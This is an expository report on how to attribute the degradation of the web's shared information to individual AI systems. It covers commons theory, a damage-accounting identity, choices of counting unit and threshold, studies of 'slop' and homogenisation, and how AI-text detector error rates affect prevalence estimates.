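# Measuring how much each AI system degrades the shared information of the web

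## What it would take to measure one system's share of the damage

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, using patterns learned from a very large body of existing writing. ChatGPT brought language models to the general public in November 2022. People now use them to write product pages, reviews, news items and encyclopedia entries, and much of this text ends up on the public web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that in August 2026 about a quarter of the web pages an automated crawler can reach contained text that a language model had written or revised.

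Some of that text is useful and some of it is junk, which critics often call pollution. Regulators ask how much of a pollutant each source emitted, and the same question here is how much of the damage each model caused. Models from several companies wrote that quarter of the web, along with models that anyone can download and run at home. An inspector can put an instrument on a factory chimney, but it is much less clear what the equivalent would be for text. Without one, nobody could enforce a quota, meaning a numerical limit on the pollution that one system or company may cause.

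### The information commons

The resource at risk is the information commons, the publicly accessible text that people read and developers train models on. Nobody owns it as a whole, and anybody can add to it. Hess and Ostrom (2007) describe a commons as a resource shared by a group and subject to social dilemmas, situations in which each person's sensible choice leaves the group worse off. They apply the term to all kinds of knowledge and list pollution and degradation among the typical threats to it. They report that web users were already complaining of "pollution" in the mid-1990s.

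The theory behind this comes from fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, and it needs some adjustment before it applies to text. In the best-known story of a failing commons, the biologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 "tragedy of the commons", herdsmen ruin a pasture by putting too many cattle on it. Economists sort goods by how hard it is to keep people out and how much one person's use reduces what is left for others. Fish in the open sea are hard to fence off, and each catch leaves fewer for everyone else. Useful knowledge is just as hard to fence off, but a thousand people can read the same page and leave it intact.

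The damage comes from what people add to the web. Someone looking up a medicine's side effects can still, in principle, reach the one careful page on the subject, but has to find it among many more pages that resemble it. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) raises this concern about shared resources such as Wikipedia, where a flood of machine-written content can make good material harder to find and increase the need for moderation, whether or not the contributors meant well. Readers run short of attention and of the ability to tell good material from bad. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, build this into a mathematical model of the information market. Each reader sees an imperfect signal of a text's quality and decides whether checking it is worth the effort. Checking also helps other readers by keeping the signals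 informative, but nobody pays the checker for that benefit, so people check too little, and more pollution makes the signals even noisier.

Whether outsiders can be excluded also matters. *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* (Hess and Ostrom, 2003) distinguishes common property, where a defined group may exclude outsiders, from open access, where no one may exclude anyone. Under open access, nobody has a reason to conserve the resource or invest in it. For people who post content, most of the public web is close to open access, though sites with active moderators, such as Wikipedia, look more like managed property.

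Ostrom's field research found that groups that sustained a shared resource for a long time tended to have clear boundaries, a way to monitor members, and penalties that rose with the seriousness of the offence. These arrangements require that someone can see who did what. The findings come from small, homogeneous communities, and Hess and Ostrom leave open whether they apply to something as large as the knowledge commons. Five years later, in *The Unfolding of the Knowledge Commons*, Hess (2012) still listed the lack of research testing them on global commons among the field's main gaps.

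### Diffuse harm

A few million machine-written pages about garden hoses can make a search for garden hoses useless, though any one of them does almost no harm to anyone. This kind of harm is diffuse, meaning that it builds up from many small acts and spreads thinly over many people, so no single act or victim stands out.

Smuha's *Beyond the individual* (2021) gives the most useful legal account of why this causes trouble. She distinguishes harm to an identifiable individual, harm to a group (the sum of what its members suffer), and harm to society, which is a setback to an interest that everyone shares beyond their private ones. Her examples are biased face recognition, the manipulation of voters and the use of AI in official decisions, but a polluted web has most of the features she lists. Societal harm usually comes from repetition and tends to show up late, which makes its cause harder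 to establish. The loss to each person is often too small to make a complaint worthwhile, which she calls the threshold problem. The harm also has many contributors, since several components interact inside one AI system, several people are involved inside the organisation that uses it, and many organisations do the same thing at once.

The practice may also be legal. In *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis for Sweden's National Board of Trade, Lund argues that European rules act mainly on illegality or clear individual harm. The effects of lawful AI systems on a whole population, she argues, are gradual and cumulative, which makes them hard to attribute to a specific actor or breach. Lund is writing about ranking, recommendation and nudging, but the same problem applies to the garden-hose pages, because publishing dull writing is legal.

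Environmental law has faced this problem before, and Smuha points to its common standards of measurement, public monitoring agencies and rights to information that do not depend on showing a personal injury. She concedes that the analogy is imperfect because an oil spill is easier to measure than damage to an abstract interest. She suggests breaking the abstract interest into more concrete elements and measuring those.

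### Why a rule about outputs does not capture it

Instead of measuring the damage, a developer could give its model a rule against polluting the web's shared information. Developers already give their models rules of conduct, and much of that guidance applies to one reply at a time. Under Anthropic's published guidelines for its Claude models, for example, the right answer to a self-described nurse who asks about medication overdoses depends on the setting, including what the business that built the product has indicated about its users. The danger in such a case is easy to picture because a particular answer could put a particular person at risk.

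Suppose a shop owner asks an AI system for 400 words on garden hoses and gets an accurate, civil reply. Inspecting the text can't reveal any harm, because the harm depends on whether the owner publishes it, how many near-identical pages are already online, and what would have been on the page otherwise. A developer can forbid flagrant cases, such as a request for five hundred fake reviews, but separate requests for the same reviews, spread over five hundred accounts, look like ordinary use.

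A small tax on every page, modeled on a pollution tax, might still turn the total into a rule for each reply. Zhang and Zhang include such a tax among their remedies. But the tax should equal the harm that one more page does, so somebody has to estimate that harm before setting it. A limit on the total would likewise require an estimate of the total first.

### The basic terms

A system here means a particular model in the form people use, and the provider is the company that offers it. A deployer, a business that builds the model into its own product, often stands between the provider and the reader. Anthropic, for instance, offers Claude through its own apps, through a platform for software developers, and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The garden-hose page may have come from a shop owner using a marketing tool whose maker rents the model through one of those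 cloud services. The provider may then know that it sold the text but not where the text ended up.

An open-weight model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public, so anyone can download the model and run it without the provider's involvement or the developer's control. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026), a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, identifies misuse of these models as harder to prevent and trace.

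AI-generated text is text whose wording came wholly or mostly from a language model. AI-assisted text is text that a person wrote or planned and a model edited or partly wrote. The one-in-four figure covers both. Prevalence is the true share of such text in a defined set, and it can vary greatly with the set chosen. The stock is everything online at a given moment, and the flow is what people newly publish in a given period. If a website has 900 old pages, all by human writers, and adds 100 this month, half of them AI-generated, prevalence is 50% in the flow and 5% in the stock.

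Detectors and watermarks come up throughout this subject. A detector is a program that estimates from the wording alone whether a language model produced a text. It misses some machine text and flags some human text, so the share of pages it flags is not the share that models wrote. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to a text as the model generates it, and that someone with the key can test for later. A watermark can indicate which provider's model produced a text, while an ordinary detector usually aims only to separate machine text from human text. Identifying the specific model, called model attribution, is a further step.

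### The accounting identity

With these terms it is possible to write down what "one system's share of the damage" means:

damage from a system = (volume of text × share that is AI × the system's share of the AI text × harm per unit) − harm that would have occurred anyway

This identity is true by definition, provided that the terms use the same units and that harm per unit means the average over that system's text. It splits one intractable question into five that researchers can at least study separately. The numbers below are invented.

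The first figure needed is the volume of new pages. A country's websites might, for example, publish 1,000,000 in a month. Public web archives or the platforms' own counts could supply this number. It is the easiest of the five figures to obtain, though archives miss pages their crawlers cannot reach.

Suppose 25% of those pages, or 250,000, contain AI text. Researchers would estimate this share using detectors and correct for the detectors' errors. Pages from before 2022 help with that correction, since almost everything a detector flags among them must be a false alarm.

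The system's share of the AI text is harder to measure. Suppose it is 20%, or 50,000 pages. An investigator might estimate it from stylistic differences between models, watermarks, or the provider's records of the system's output. All three methods are harder to use with open-weight models, where there may be no provider keeping records and users may be able to switch off any watermark.

Measuring harm per unit requires first choosing what to count as harm. If the measure is readers' wasted time, and each page wastes three minutes in total, the system's 50,000 pages waste 150,000 minutes. Experiments with readers could help estimate the minutes wasted per page. Other kinds of harm would require different evidence, perhaps surveys of trust or tests of what happens to new models when developers train them on old models' output. Zhang and Zhang propose an index that combines the polluted share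 of readers' attention, the loss of economic welfare, the decay of trust, and the gap between the technologies for generating and detecting text. All four parts describe the information market as a whole, and none records which model wrote the text. Their definition of pollution also covers low-quality content regardless of who produced it. Some AI text is good, so the average harm per page could be small or even negative for some systems.

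The last step is to subtract the damage that would have happened without the system. Many of its users would have gone to a rival, some would have hired a writer, and others would have dropped the idea. This imagined world is the counterfactual baseline. If the replacement pages would have wasted 120,000 minutes of readers' time in the month, compared with the actual 150,000, the system's marginal contribution is the difference of 30,000 minutes, or 500 hours. Nobody can observe the baseline directly. The closest evidence would come from an interruption, such as an outage or a national ban, or from comparing what people published before and after a launch.

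The first four terms are multiplied together, so their errors multiply too. The table keeps the volume fixed and gives every other term a respectable range for this kind of estimate.

| | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New pages | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share that is AI | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| System's share of the AI text | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Minutes wasted per page | 1 | 3 | 5 |
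| Minutes wasted, before subtraction | 20,000 | 150,000 | 450,000 |
| Part that would have occurred anyway | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| Minutes due to the system | 1,000 | 30,000 | 225,000 |

The highest answer is 225 times the lowest if every error runs in the same direction, though in practice some would cancel. Uncertainty about the share of AI text, the quantity behind the one-in-four figure, contributes a factor of only 1.5, so even a perfect detector of AI text would leave a 150-fold range. The rest comes from uncertainty about the system's share (a factor of 3), the harm per page (5), and the baseline (10).

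The subtraction has a second problem, which better data would not fix. If five identical systems each produced a fifth of the AI text, removing any one of them would save readers only 30,000 minutes, because most of its users would move to the other four. The five marginal contributions would add up to 150,000 minutes. If all five were removed at once, users would have no rival to move to, and perhaps only a fifth of the pages would be written at all. If those pages were as bad as the ones they replaced, readers would save 600,000 minutes. A regulator who charged each provider only for its marginal contribution would therefore leave three quarters of the joint damage unassigned.

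## What to count: text, readers reached or harm done

The unit used in the accounting identity can determine which AI system looks worst. Regulators can compare power stations by the tonnes of sulphur dioxide they emit, because one tonne is chemically the same as another. But a thousand words of AI text could be a useful manual or one of hundreds of near-copies of the same page. The table lists six candidate units, from the amount of text to its effects.

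| Unit | What it captures | What it misses | Who could measure it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens (words or pieces of words) | How much text a system produces | Whether anyone publishes or reads it | The provider |
| Pages | How much of the web contains AI text | Page length and readership | Anyone with a web archive and a detector |
| Whole sites | Publishers that rely mainly on AI | AI pages on mostly human sites | The same people, if they test many pages per site |
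| Page views | What readers come across | What readers make of it | Search engines, platforms, panels of volunteers |
| False statements | Inaccuracy | Accurate but useless text | Fact-checkers, on small samples |
| Lost diversity | Sameness across many texts | The quality of any one text | Researchers with large samples |

Tokens are the closest equivalent to tonnes. Providers usually charge software developers by the token, so they already keep a count. But that count includes private emails, code and abandoned drafts, most of which never reach the information commons.

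Outsiders can count pages more easily. Visokay and colleagues include any page with at least 500 characters of main text, which gives a short notice the same weight as a long guide. Counting sites has a similar weakness, because a site with 15 pages counts as much as one with 15 million. It can also leave out most small sites. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classifies a website only if it finds 15 pages there with enough English prose to test, and 117,069 (9%) of the roughly 1.3 million sites it drew from a web archive qualified.

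Page views come closer to what people experience. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6% of pages in the best-connected tier of the web and 27.5% in the least-connected. If readers split their time equally between those two tiers, about 20% of the pages they saw would contain AI text. Links alone can't show the real split, because people also reach pages through searches and apps. Platforms hold the traffic data, but researchers can also study browsing records, as in Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025). Even a perfect count of views would not distinguish helpful pages from useless ones.

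False statements and lost diversity are closer to actual harm, but they take a lot of work to measure and are hard to attribute to particular systems. Diversity is a property of a whole collection of pages, so a single page has no diversity score, and customers of rival systems contribute to the same collection.

### Where assistance becomes generation

Before counting pages or sites, researchers have to decide how much AI involvement makes a page count. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) set a low threshold in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study. They counted every page that their detector scored 0.2 or higher on a scale from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI). Pew chose that cutoff to bring the totals close to those of a commercial detector, Pangram 3.3, and the two detectors then agreed on 96% of pages. Matching another detector is a sensible way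 to calibrate one, but it doesn't show that a page scoring 0.2 does any harm.

A stricter rule counts a text only if a model wrote most of it. The marketing firm Graphite uses such a rule to count newly published articles. He and Govindan apply the strictest of the three rules, looking for sites where most or all of the prose is machine-written. They combine detector scores from 15 pages per site into a single verdict and deliberately exclude sites where people write the text and a model polishes it. To test this exclusion, they had models rewrite the pages of 328 human-written sites. Their classifier labelled at most three of these sites as AI-dominant in any trial.

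The rules can give very different results, as this invented example shows. Five websites have 20 pages each. For simplicity, the detector score equals the share of the wording that came from a model.

| Site | What the model did | Pages counted at 20% or more | Pages counted above 50% | Pages on AI-dominant sites | Monthly views |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hose reviews | Wrote everything | 20 | 20 | 20 | 200 |
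| Plumber's blog | Reworded 30% of each page | 20 | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| Local news | Wrote 8 pages and left 12 alone | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8,000 |
| Gardening club | Corrected 5% of each page | 0 | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| Personal diary | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Total | | 48 | 28 | 20 | 10,000 |

The same 100 pages contain 48, 28 or 20 AI pages, depending on the counting rule. If every page on a site gets equal traffic, those pages receive 42%, 34% and 2% of the views, respectively. The site rule gives only 2% because it excludes the eight AI articles on the popular news site.

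The rules also divide responsibility differently. If one system wrote the hose reviews and another reworded the plumber's blog, each accounts for 20 pages at the 20% threshold, but the second accounts for none under the majority rule. A provider would prefer the majority rule if its customers mostly edit their own drafts, and the low threshold if they mostly generate text from scratch.

An even looser rule would count any edit, bringing the example to 68 pages. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rule in one of its test categories. The lightest edits in one of its datasets changed a median of only 2% of the words. The paper does not score Pangram on that category because Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only after the editing passes a threshold.

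### Prose and ideas

All these rules concern wording. Desai and colleagues separate a document's prose (its words) from its ideas (the claims, events and organisation the author chose). A person or a model can supply each, which gives four combinations.

A page's ideas and prose can come from different sources. A shop owner might dictate a rough account of 20 years of hose repairs and ask a model to write it up, while a competitor might ask the model which hose to recommend and why, then type the answer in fresh words. Most detectors would flag only the shop owner's page, although it adds something new to the web and the competitor's page repeats an answer anyone could get from the model.

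Software can now detect whether a text's ideas came from a human or an AI, at least on test documents. Across about 36,000 documents, Desai and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 Sol identified the source of the ideas with 90% accuracy, averaged over the four combinations of human or AI ideas with human or AI prose. IdeaLens, a purpose-built detector, was 87% accurate. AI ideas in human prose were difficult to identify, and on a smaller sample the recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google got between 30% and 98% of these right. The same models all did well on fully human text, but their results vary too much on this case to start counting AI ideas on the web.

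### Six tests of harm

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026), Dolezal, Alam and colleagues made the broadest attempt to test for harm directly. They sampled English pages from the Internet Archive for 33 monthly intervals between August 2022 and May 2025. They ran a commercial detector on the longest paragraph of each page to get an overall AI score for each month. They then turned six common complaints about AI text into measurable signals and checked whether each signal moved with the AI score. They also asked US adults whether they agreed with the complaints.

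| Complaint | Signal | Correlation with AI score | p-value | Adults who agreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideas and viewpoints are narrowing | Similarity of meaning between pairs of pages | 0.47 | 0.004 | 60.9% |
| False information is more frequent | Share of checked claims that evidence contradicts | −0.19 | 0.27 | 75.1% |
| Writing is artificially cheerful | Share of pages with positive sentiment | 0.56 | 0.0003 | 72.0% |
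| Articles cite fewer outside sources | Outbound links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 | 69.9% |
| Text is longer but has less content | How far a program can compress it | −0.02 | 0.89 | 60.7% |
| Individual styles are disappearing | Shared three-character sequences between pairs of pages | 0.24 | 0.17 | 83.0% |

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if the two quantities were unrelated, and the researchers treated values below 0.05 as significant. Only cheerfulness and similarity of meaning had significant correlations. Both would also meet the stricter cutoff of about 0.008 that statisticians often use for six tests at once.

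Individual pages showed the same pattern. Average similarity was 0.0701 among AI pages, 33% higher than the 0.0526 among other pages, though both figures are low on a scale that goes up to 1. The average positive-sentiment score was 0.70 for AI pages and 0.34 for other pages.

The monthly correlations are weak evidence that AI caused the changes. The AI share rose through most of the period, so it would correlate with anything else that rose between 2022 and 2025. Growth in pages from online shops, or a change in what the Archive collects, could have produced the same correlations. Neighbouring months also resemble each other, so 33 months contain less information than 33 independent observations. Correlating the month-to-month changes, or comparing languages or types of site that adopted AI at different times, would be a stricter test.

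Comparing AI pages with human pages removes the time trend but doesn't control for subject matter. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on about one in ten .com pages and one in a hundred .edu pages, and He and Govindan found that AI-dominant sites sell goods and services more often than other sites do. Sales pages are cheerful and fairly similar whoever writes them. A fair comparison would first match pages on topic and purpose.

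The four null results are also weak evidence. With 33 months of data, a correlation has to be above roughly 0.34 or below −0.34 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.3, a test of this size would miss it more than half the time. For style, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.5, so the data are compatible with no effect or with one as strong as the effect on meaning. These calculations treat the months as independent, which makes the study look more precise than it is. The measure of style is also crude, because three-character sequences reflect a page's topic as well as its author's voice.

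The test of factual accuracy had very little data for each month. A model extracted up to five claims per page, and 50 recruits checked the claims from five pages each. That gives at most 1,250 verdicts, or about 38 a month, and some were repeat checks of the same claims. If 10% of all claims were false, chance alone would typically move the monthly figure by about five percentage points. The error rate also included only claims that reliable evidence contradicted, so it would usually omit an invented customer testimonial, because nobody can find evidence against it.

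Even a perfectly measured error rate would not tell us how many false claims are online. If 5% of claims are false both before and after AI arrives, but the number of pages doubles, so does the number of false claims. The survey asked whether people encounter false information more often, which also depends on what they read. Three quarters of respondents could be right about that even if the error rate per claim stays the same.

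The survey still deserves some caution as a measure of harm. No significant result supported the most common complaint, that individual styles are disappearing. Respondents' opinions also varied with their attitudes to AI. Among those who took a side, 91.3% of people with a less favourable view of AI's effect on society agreed with the complaints, compared with 71.1% of the others. The reported shares who agreed, were neutral and disagreed about false information add up to 110%, so at least one is wrong.

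### Defining and scoring slop

The harm is popularly called "slop". *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) cites the Cambridge Dictionary's 2025 definition, which covers very low-quality internet content, "especially when it is created by artificial intelligence". Counting units of slop would be convenient because it would exclude good AI text.

Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked 19 specialists in fields such as journalism, linguistics and philosophy what they meant by "slop", and grouped the answers into three themes: how useful the information is, how accurate and unbiased it is, and how well the text is written. Three professional editors then marked up news articles and answers to search queries. The editors often highlighted the same passages, with overlaps of 64% to 80% in the articles, but they hardly agreed on whether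 a whole text was slop. Their agreement scores ranged from −0.12 to 0.11, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers caution that this measure gives low scores when a label is rare, but a second measure that allows for rarity reached only 0.21.

Automatic scoring did no better. Given the editors' guide, GPT-5 labelled 8% of texts as slop, while the human editors labelled about a third. It found only 12% of the texts the editors had labelled as slop.

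Some features of slop lie outside the text. *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026) lists three typical features of slop: surface competence with little behind it, far less effort than the same work would take without AI, and suitability for mass production. A detector can't measure how much effort went into a page. Li and Banks conclude from 516 Reddit posts and comments, mainly about images and video, that whether something is slop depends partly on whether its audience disputes it. By that definition, the same page could be slop on one forum and entertainment on another.

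*SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) avoids the dispute by counting surface habits separately for each system. The researchers gave 18 models 112 everyday writing tasks, up to ten times each, and scored the 19,928 results on excess length, repeated openings, uniform paragraphs and stock phrases. Kimi K2.6 had the lowest slop score, 21.1, and Mistral Large the highest, 40.6. The order between them was unstable. The researchers reweighted the four habits at random 500 times and never reproduced the full ranking, and when they resampled the tasks, only Mistral Large kept a clear position. Three extremely long replies out of 1,120 were enough to give DeepSeek V4 Pro the worst score for length. A regulator could perhaps use such a test to identify an extreme case, but not to set 18 different limits. The test also covers only what models write on request, which may differ from what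 their users publish.

Narrower definitions work better. In *Science or Slop?*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) look for breaks in scientific papers' reasoning, such as claims with nothing leading up to them, citations that connect to nothing, and results without a concrete example. They paired 390 AI-generated papers with human papers on similar problems, and their six measures identified the AI paper in 85.9% of pairs, compared with 68.7% for a standard text detector. Papers with worse scores also tended to get lower reviewer ratings at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in data going back to 2017. Most of those years came before ChatGPT, so the measures evidently respond to weak papers in general. That helps if the aim is to measure harm, but it makes the score a poor guide to who wrote the paper.

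In the same work, Oh and colleagues told a model about the measures and asked it to revise its papers accordingly. The scores improved but the reasoning did not. A quota based on slop risks the same result, because providers would have a strong incentive to train their models for the score.

### Does AI make writing more alike?

Studies of homogenisation, the loss of variety in writing, seem to contradict each other because they compare different things. Roongta and colleagues summarise two large ones. Sourati and colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and found that writing assistants reduced the variation in complexity and weakened the features that distinguish individual authors. Gude and colleagues compared generations of models and found that those trained to follow instructions used less varied vocabulary and sentence structure than their predecessors. Roongta and colleagues instead compared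 18 models with human emails, blogs, tweets and workplace chat from before ChatGPT, and found that every model used a more varied vocabulary than people did in all four kinds of writing.

These results can all be true, because a model can use a wide vocabulary within each text and still write much the same text for everyone who asks. The harm to the commons comes from sameness between texts, which a vocabulary score for single texts does not measure. Roongta and colleagues' human writers also answered different prompts from the models, so the comparison sets only a rough standard.

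Specific writing habits are easier to track across the web. Bestvater and colleagues compared pages published after ChatGPT's release and found that em dashes had become about twice as frequent since 2023. Constructions like "it's not just X, it's Y" had nearly tripled but remained rare. Some AI mannerisms have therefore clearly spread, even though Dolezal and colleagues found no significant change in their broader measure of style. These counts don't measure how much the added mannerisms harm readers.

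### Who benefits from the help

Dolezal and colleagues argue that AI can help non-native speakers and people with weaker literacy take part in public discussion, and can bring knowledge into languages with little written material online. They cite other work for these claims but do not test them with their own data. Kommers and colleagues argue on economic grounds that people want more specialised content than human writers can afford to produce, and that some of what critics call slop meets that demand.

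The choice of threshold affects these writers. A nurse who writes an article in her second language and has a model rework a third of the sentences would count as a source of AI text under the 20% rule but not under the majority rule. If she wrote it in Portuguese and had a model translate it into English, nearly all the wording would come from the model, and she would count under both rules. Only a measure of ideas would distinguish her article from a page that a content farm generated from a keyword.

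Her article may also lose some of her voice, if Sourati and colleagues' finding applies to her. The web would gain an article that might not otherwise exist and lose a little variety in style, but a count of AI pages would rise by one without reflecting either effect.

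## How AI-text detectors err and how to correct a count

The counts of AI pages in the previous section came from detectors, which miss some AI texts and flag some human ones. A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI texts it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of human texts it flags. Specificity is one minus the false positive rate. Anyone who knows these rates can turn a count of flagged pages into an estimate of prevalence. But the rates are hard to know for a particular set of pages, because they depend on how the detector works and the kind of text.

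### Two kinds of detector

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples. Pangram Labs sells one, and *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) describes another. Three of the paper's four authors worked at Pangram Labs. To build the classifier, the researchers started with human writing from before language models became widely available, including product reviews, news and short stories. They had GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write a counterpart to each human text. They also had models edit the human texts, using 303 instructions that ranged from fixing mistakes to making the text more descriptive.

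Next they scored each edited text by how far it had moved from the original. One of their two scores is based on the share of phrases in the edited version that have no close match in the original, so a text with 30% new phrases scores 0.3. They then trained an existing language model to predict the score from the edited text alone, because the original draft is not usually available. The detector learned whatever patterns predicted the score in the training examples, without explicit rules about em dashes or stock phrases, so its accuracy on a new kind of writing depends on how well those patterns hold there.

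The detector Binoculars (Hans et al., 2024) needs no labelled examples. It uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next word. A text's perplexity measures how improbable its words are, on average, according to the model. AI text tends to have low perplexity because models mostly choose probable words. But perplexity alone is a poor test, since an AI page on an obscure subject can have high perplexity and a human-written legal notice can have low perplexity.

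Binoculars compares a text's perplexity, a measure of its average surprise to a language model, with its cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are to a closely related model at the same points in the text. Cross-perplexity roughly indicates how surprising a machine's wording would be in that context. As an invented example, suppose a page's average surprise is 2.0 and its cross-perplexity is 2.5. The ratio is 0.8, so with a cutoff of 0.9 Binoculars flags the page. A human page on the same subject with an average surprise of 2.6 and the same cross-perplexity would have a ratio of 1.04 and pass.

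Binoculars is related to the likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the evidence is under two explanations. A true likelihood ratio would need the probability that a person would write those exact words, which nobody can calculate, so Binoculars compares two language models instead. The method fails on text that models have memorised. For example, when classifying websites by their Binoculars scores, He and Govindan labelled a site that hosts the Bible as AI-dominant.

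### From flagged pages to prevalence

Suppose a detector flags 10% of a set of pages. Some of these are AI pages and the rest are human pages it got wrong:

flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for prevalence gives the correction:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. The numerator subtracts the share of pages the detector would flag if humans had written all of them. The denominator is sensitivity minus the false positive rate, which is how much more often the detector flags AI text than human text.

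If a detector flags 10% of pages and has a 1% false positive rate and 90% sensitivity, prevalence is 0.09 / 0.89, or about 10%. If sensitivity is 50%, prevalence is 0.09 / 0.49, or about 18%. The table gives more combinations for the same 10% of pages flagged.

| Sensitivity | Prevalence if 1% of human pages are flagged | Prevalence if 4.5% of human pages are flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10.1% | 6.4% |
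| 50% | 18.4% | 12.1% |
| 36% | 25.7% | 17.5% |

False positives matter most when AI text is rare. If a detector with 90% sensitivity flags 3% of pages, assuming a false positive rate of 2% instead of 1% halves the estimated share of AI pages, from 2.2% to 1.1%. If it flags 25% of pages, the same change lowers the estimate only from 27% to 26%. Assuming 70% sensitivity instead of 90%, with the false positive rate kept at 1%, raises the estimate from 27% to 35%. Now that AI text is common on the web, uncertainty about how much of it detectors miss affects a count more than uncertainty about false positives.

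The correction fixes the total but can't identify which flags were wrong. He and Govindan give an example in which 5% of websites are AI-dominant and the detector has a 1% false positive rate. Out of 1,000 sites, a detector that catches every AI site flags all 50 of them and an average of 9.5 of the 950 human ones, so about one flag in six is wrong. If it catches only half the AI sites, more than a quarter of its flags are wrong. If 25% of sites were AI-dominant, a detector that catches them all would be wrong in only one flag in 34. The chance that a flag is right therefore depends on how common AI text is as well as on the detector, which is known as the base-rate problem.

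### Error rates in recent tests

*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, published by the marketing firm Graphite in May 2026, tested detectors from Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero. Graphite ran them on 15,700 articles with publication dates between January 2020 and November 2022, and counted every flag as a false positive. It then had GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 write 2,000 articles each. Copyleaks missed 0.4% of GPT-5's articles and 4.9% of Gemini's. No human edited these articles, so the test doesn't cover the common case of a person reworking a model's draft.

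Desai and colleagues tested Pangram 4.1 and several general-purpose models on 9,687 English documents that they were confident people had written. Pangram flagged none as AI-generated, and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Each caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026), the vendor's own evaluation of the previous release, reports a false positive rate of 0.0041% and a false negative rate of 0.34%.

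| Test | Detector | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed | Link to a vendor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graphite | Pangram | 1.84% of 15,700 | 1.40% of 6,000 | Vendor gave access |
| Graphite | Copyleaks | 1.84% of 15,700 | 1.97% of 6,000 | Vendor gave access |
| Graphite | GPTZero | 1.36% of 15,700 | 0.07% of 6,000 | Vendor gave access |
| Desai and colleagues | Pangram 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 | 3% | One author at Pangram Labs |
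| Desai and colleagues | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 of 9,687 | 3% | One author at Google DeepMind |
| Glickenhaus and colleagues | Pangram 4 | 0.0041% | 0.34% | Vendor's own report |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pangram 4 | 2 of 20,100 | 29% of non-English texts | Pangram gave credits |
| Visokay and colleagues | Open Pangram | 4.5% of 1.3 million | 28% of English texts | Pangram gave credits |
| Visokay and colleagues | Binoculars | 3.0% of 1.3 million | 27% of English texts | Pangram gave credits |

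The false positive rates differ more than a thousandfold, partly because they were measured on different human texts. Desai and colleagues removed troublesome material, such as machine-translated spam and old web snippets with AI summaries attached, and excluded everything in other languages. Graphite relied on the publication date given on the page, so if someone had since rewritten a 2021 article with AI, a correct flag would count as a false positive. Visokay and colleagues avoided that problem by using copies that a web archive had saved before 2022.

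A perfect score is also weaker evidence when the test is small. If a detector makes no errors on *n* texts, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts, so the false positive rate of either could still be as high as 1.5%. For Pangram 4.1, the 9,687 documents lower that limit to about 0.03%, at least for documents of that kind.

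The most accurate detectors are expensive to use on the whole web. Desai and colleagues calculate that, at its standard price, Pangram 4.1 costs $376 per 1,000 documents averaging 751 words. At that rate, the 5.1 million pages in Visokay and colleagues' sample would have cost about $1.9 million. Visokay and colleagues used Binoculars and Open Pangram, a smaller model that Pangram Labs released with EditLens and anyone can run. GPT-6.1 Sol would cost $27 per 1,000 documents, so price may soon be less of an obstacle.

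### Where the errors fall

Visokay and colleagues set the cutoff for Open Pangram so that it flagged 1% of human text in a standard test set. At that cutoff, it flagged 4.5% of English web pages from before 2022. The rate also varied by type of page, and the two detectors often did poorly on different types.

| Pages from before 2022 | Flagged by Open Pangram | Flagged by Binoculars |
| --- | --- | --- |
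| .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 500 to 900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| English and another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |

All but the last row cover English-only pages. Open Pangram's false positives clustered on particular websites, which suggests that they were triggered more by page templates than by the prose. Applying a single average false-positive rate to every page would cause serious errors. If Open Pangram flagged 10% of a set of bilingual pages, subtracting the 4.5% average would make some of them appear to be AI-written, even though the detector flags far more than 10% of human-written bilingual pages.

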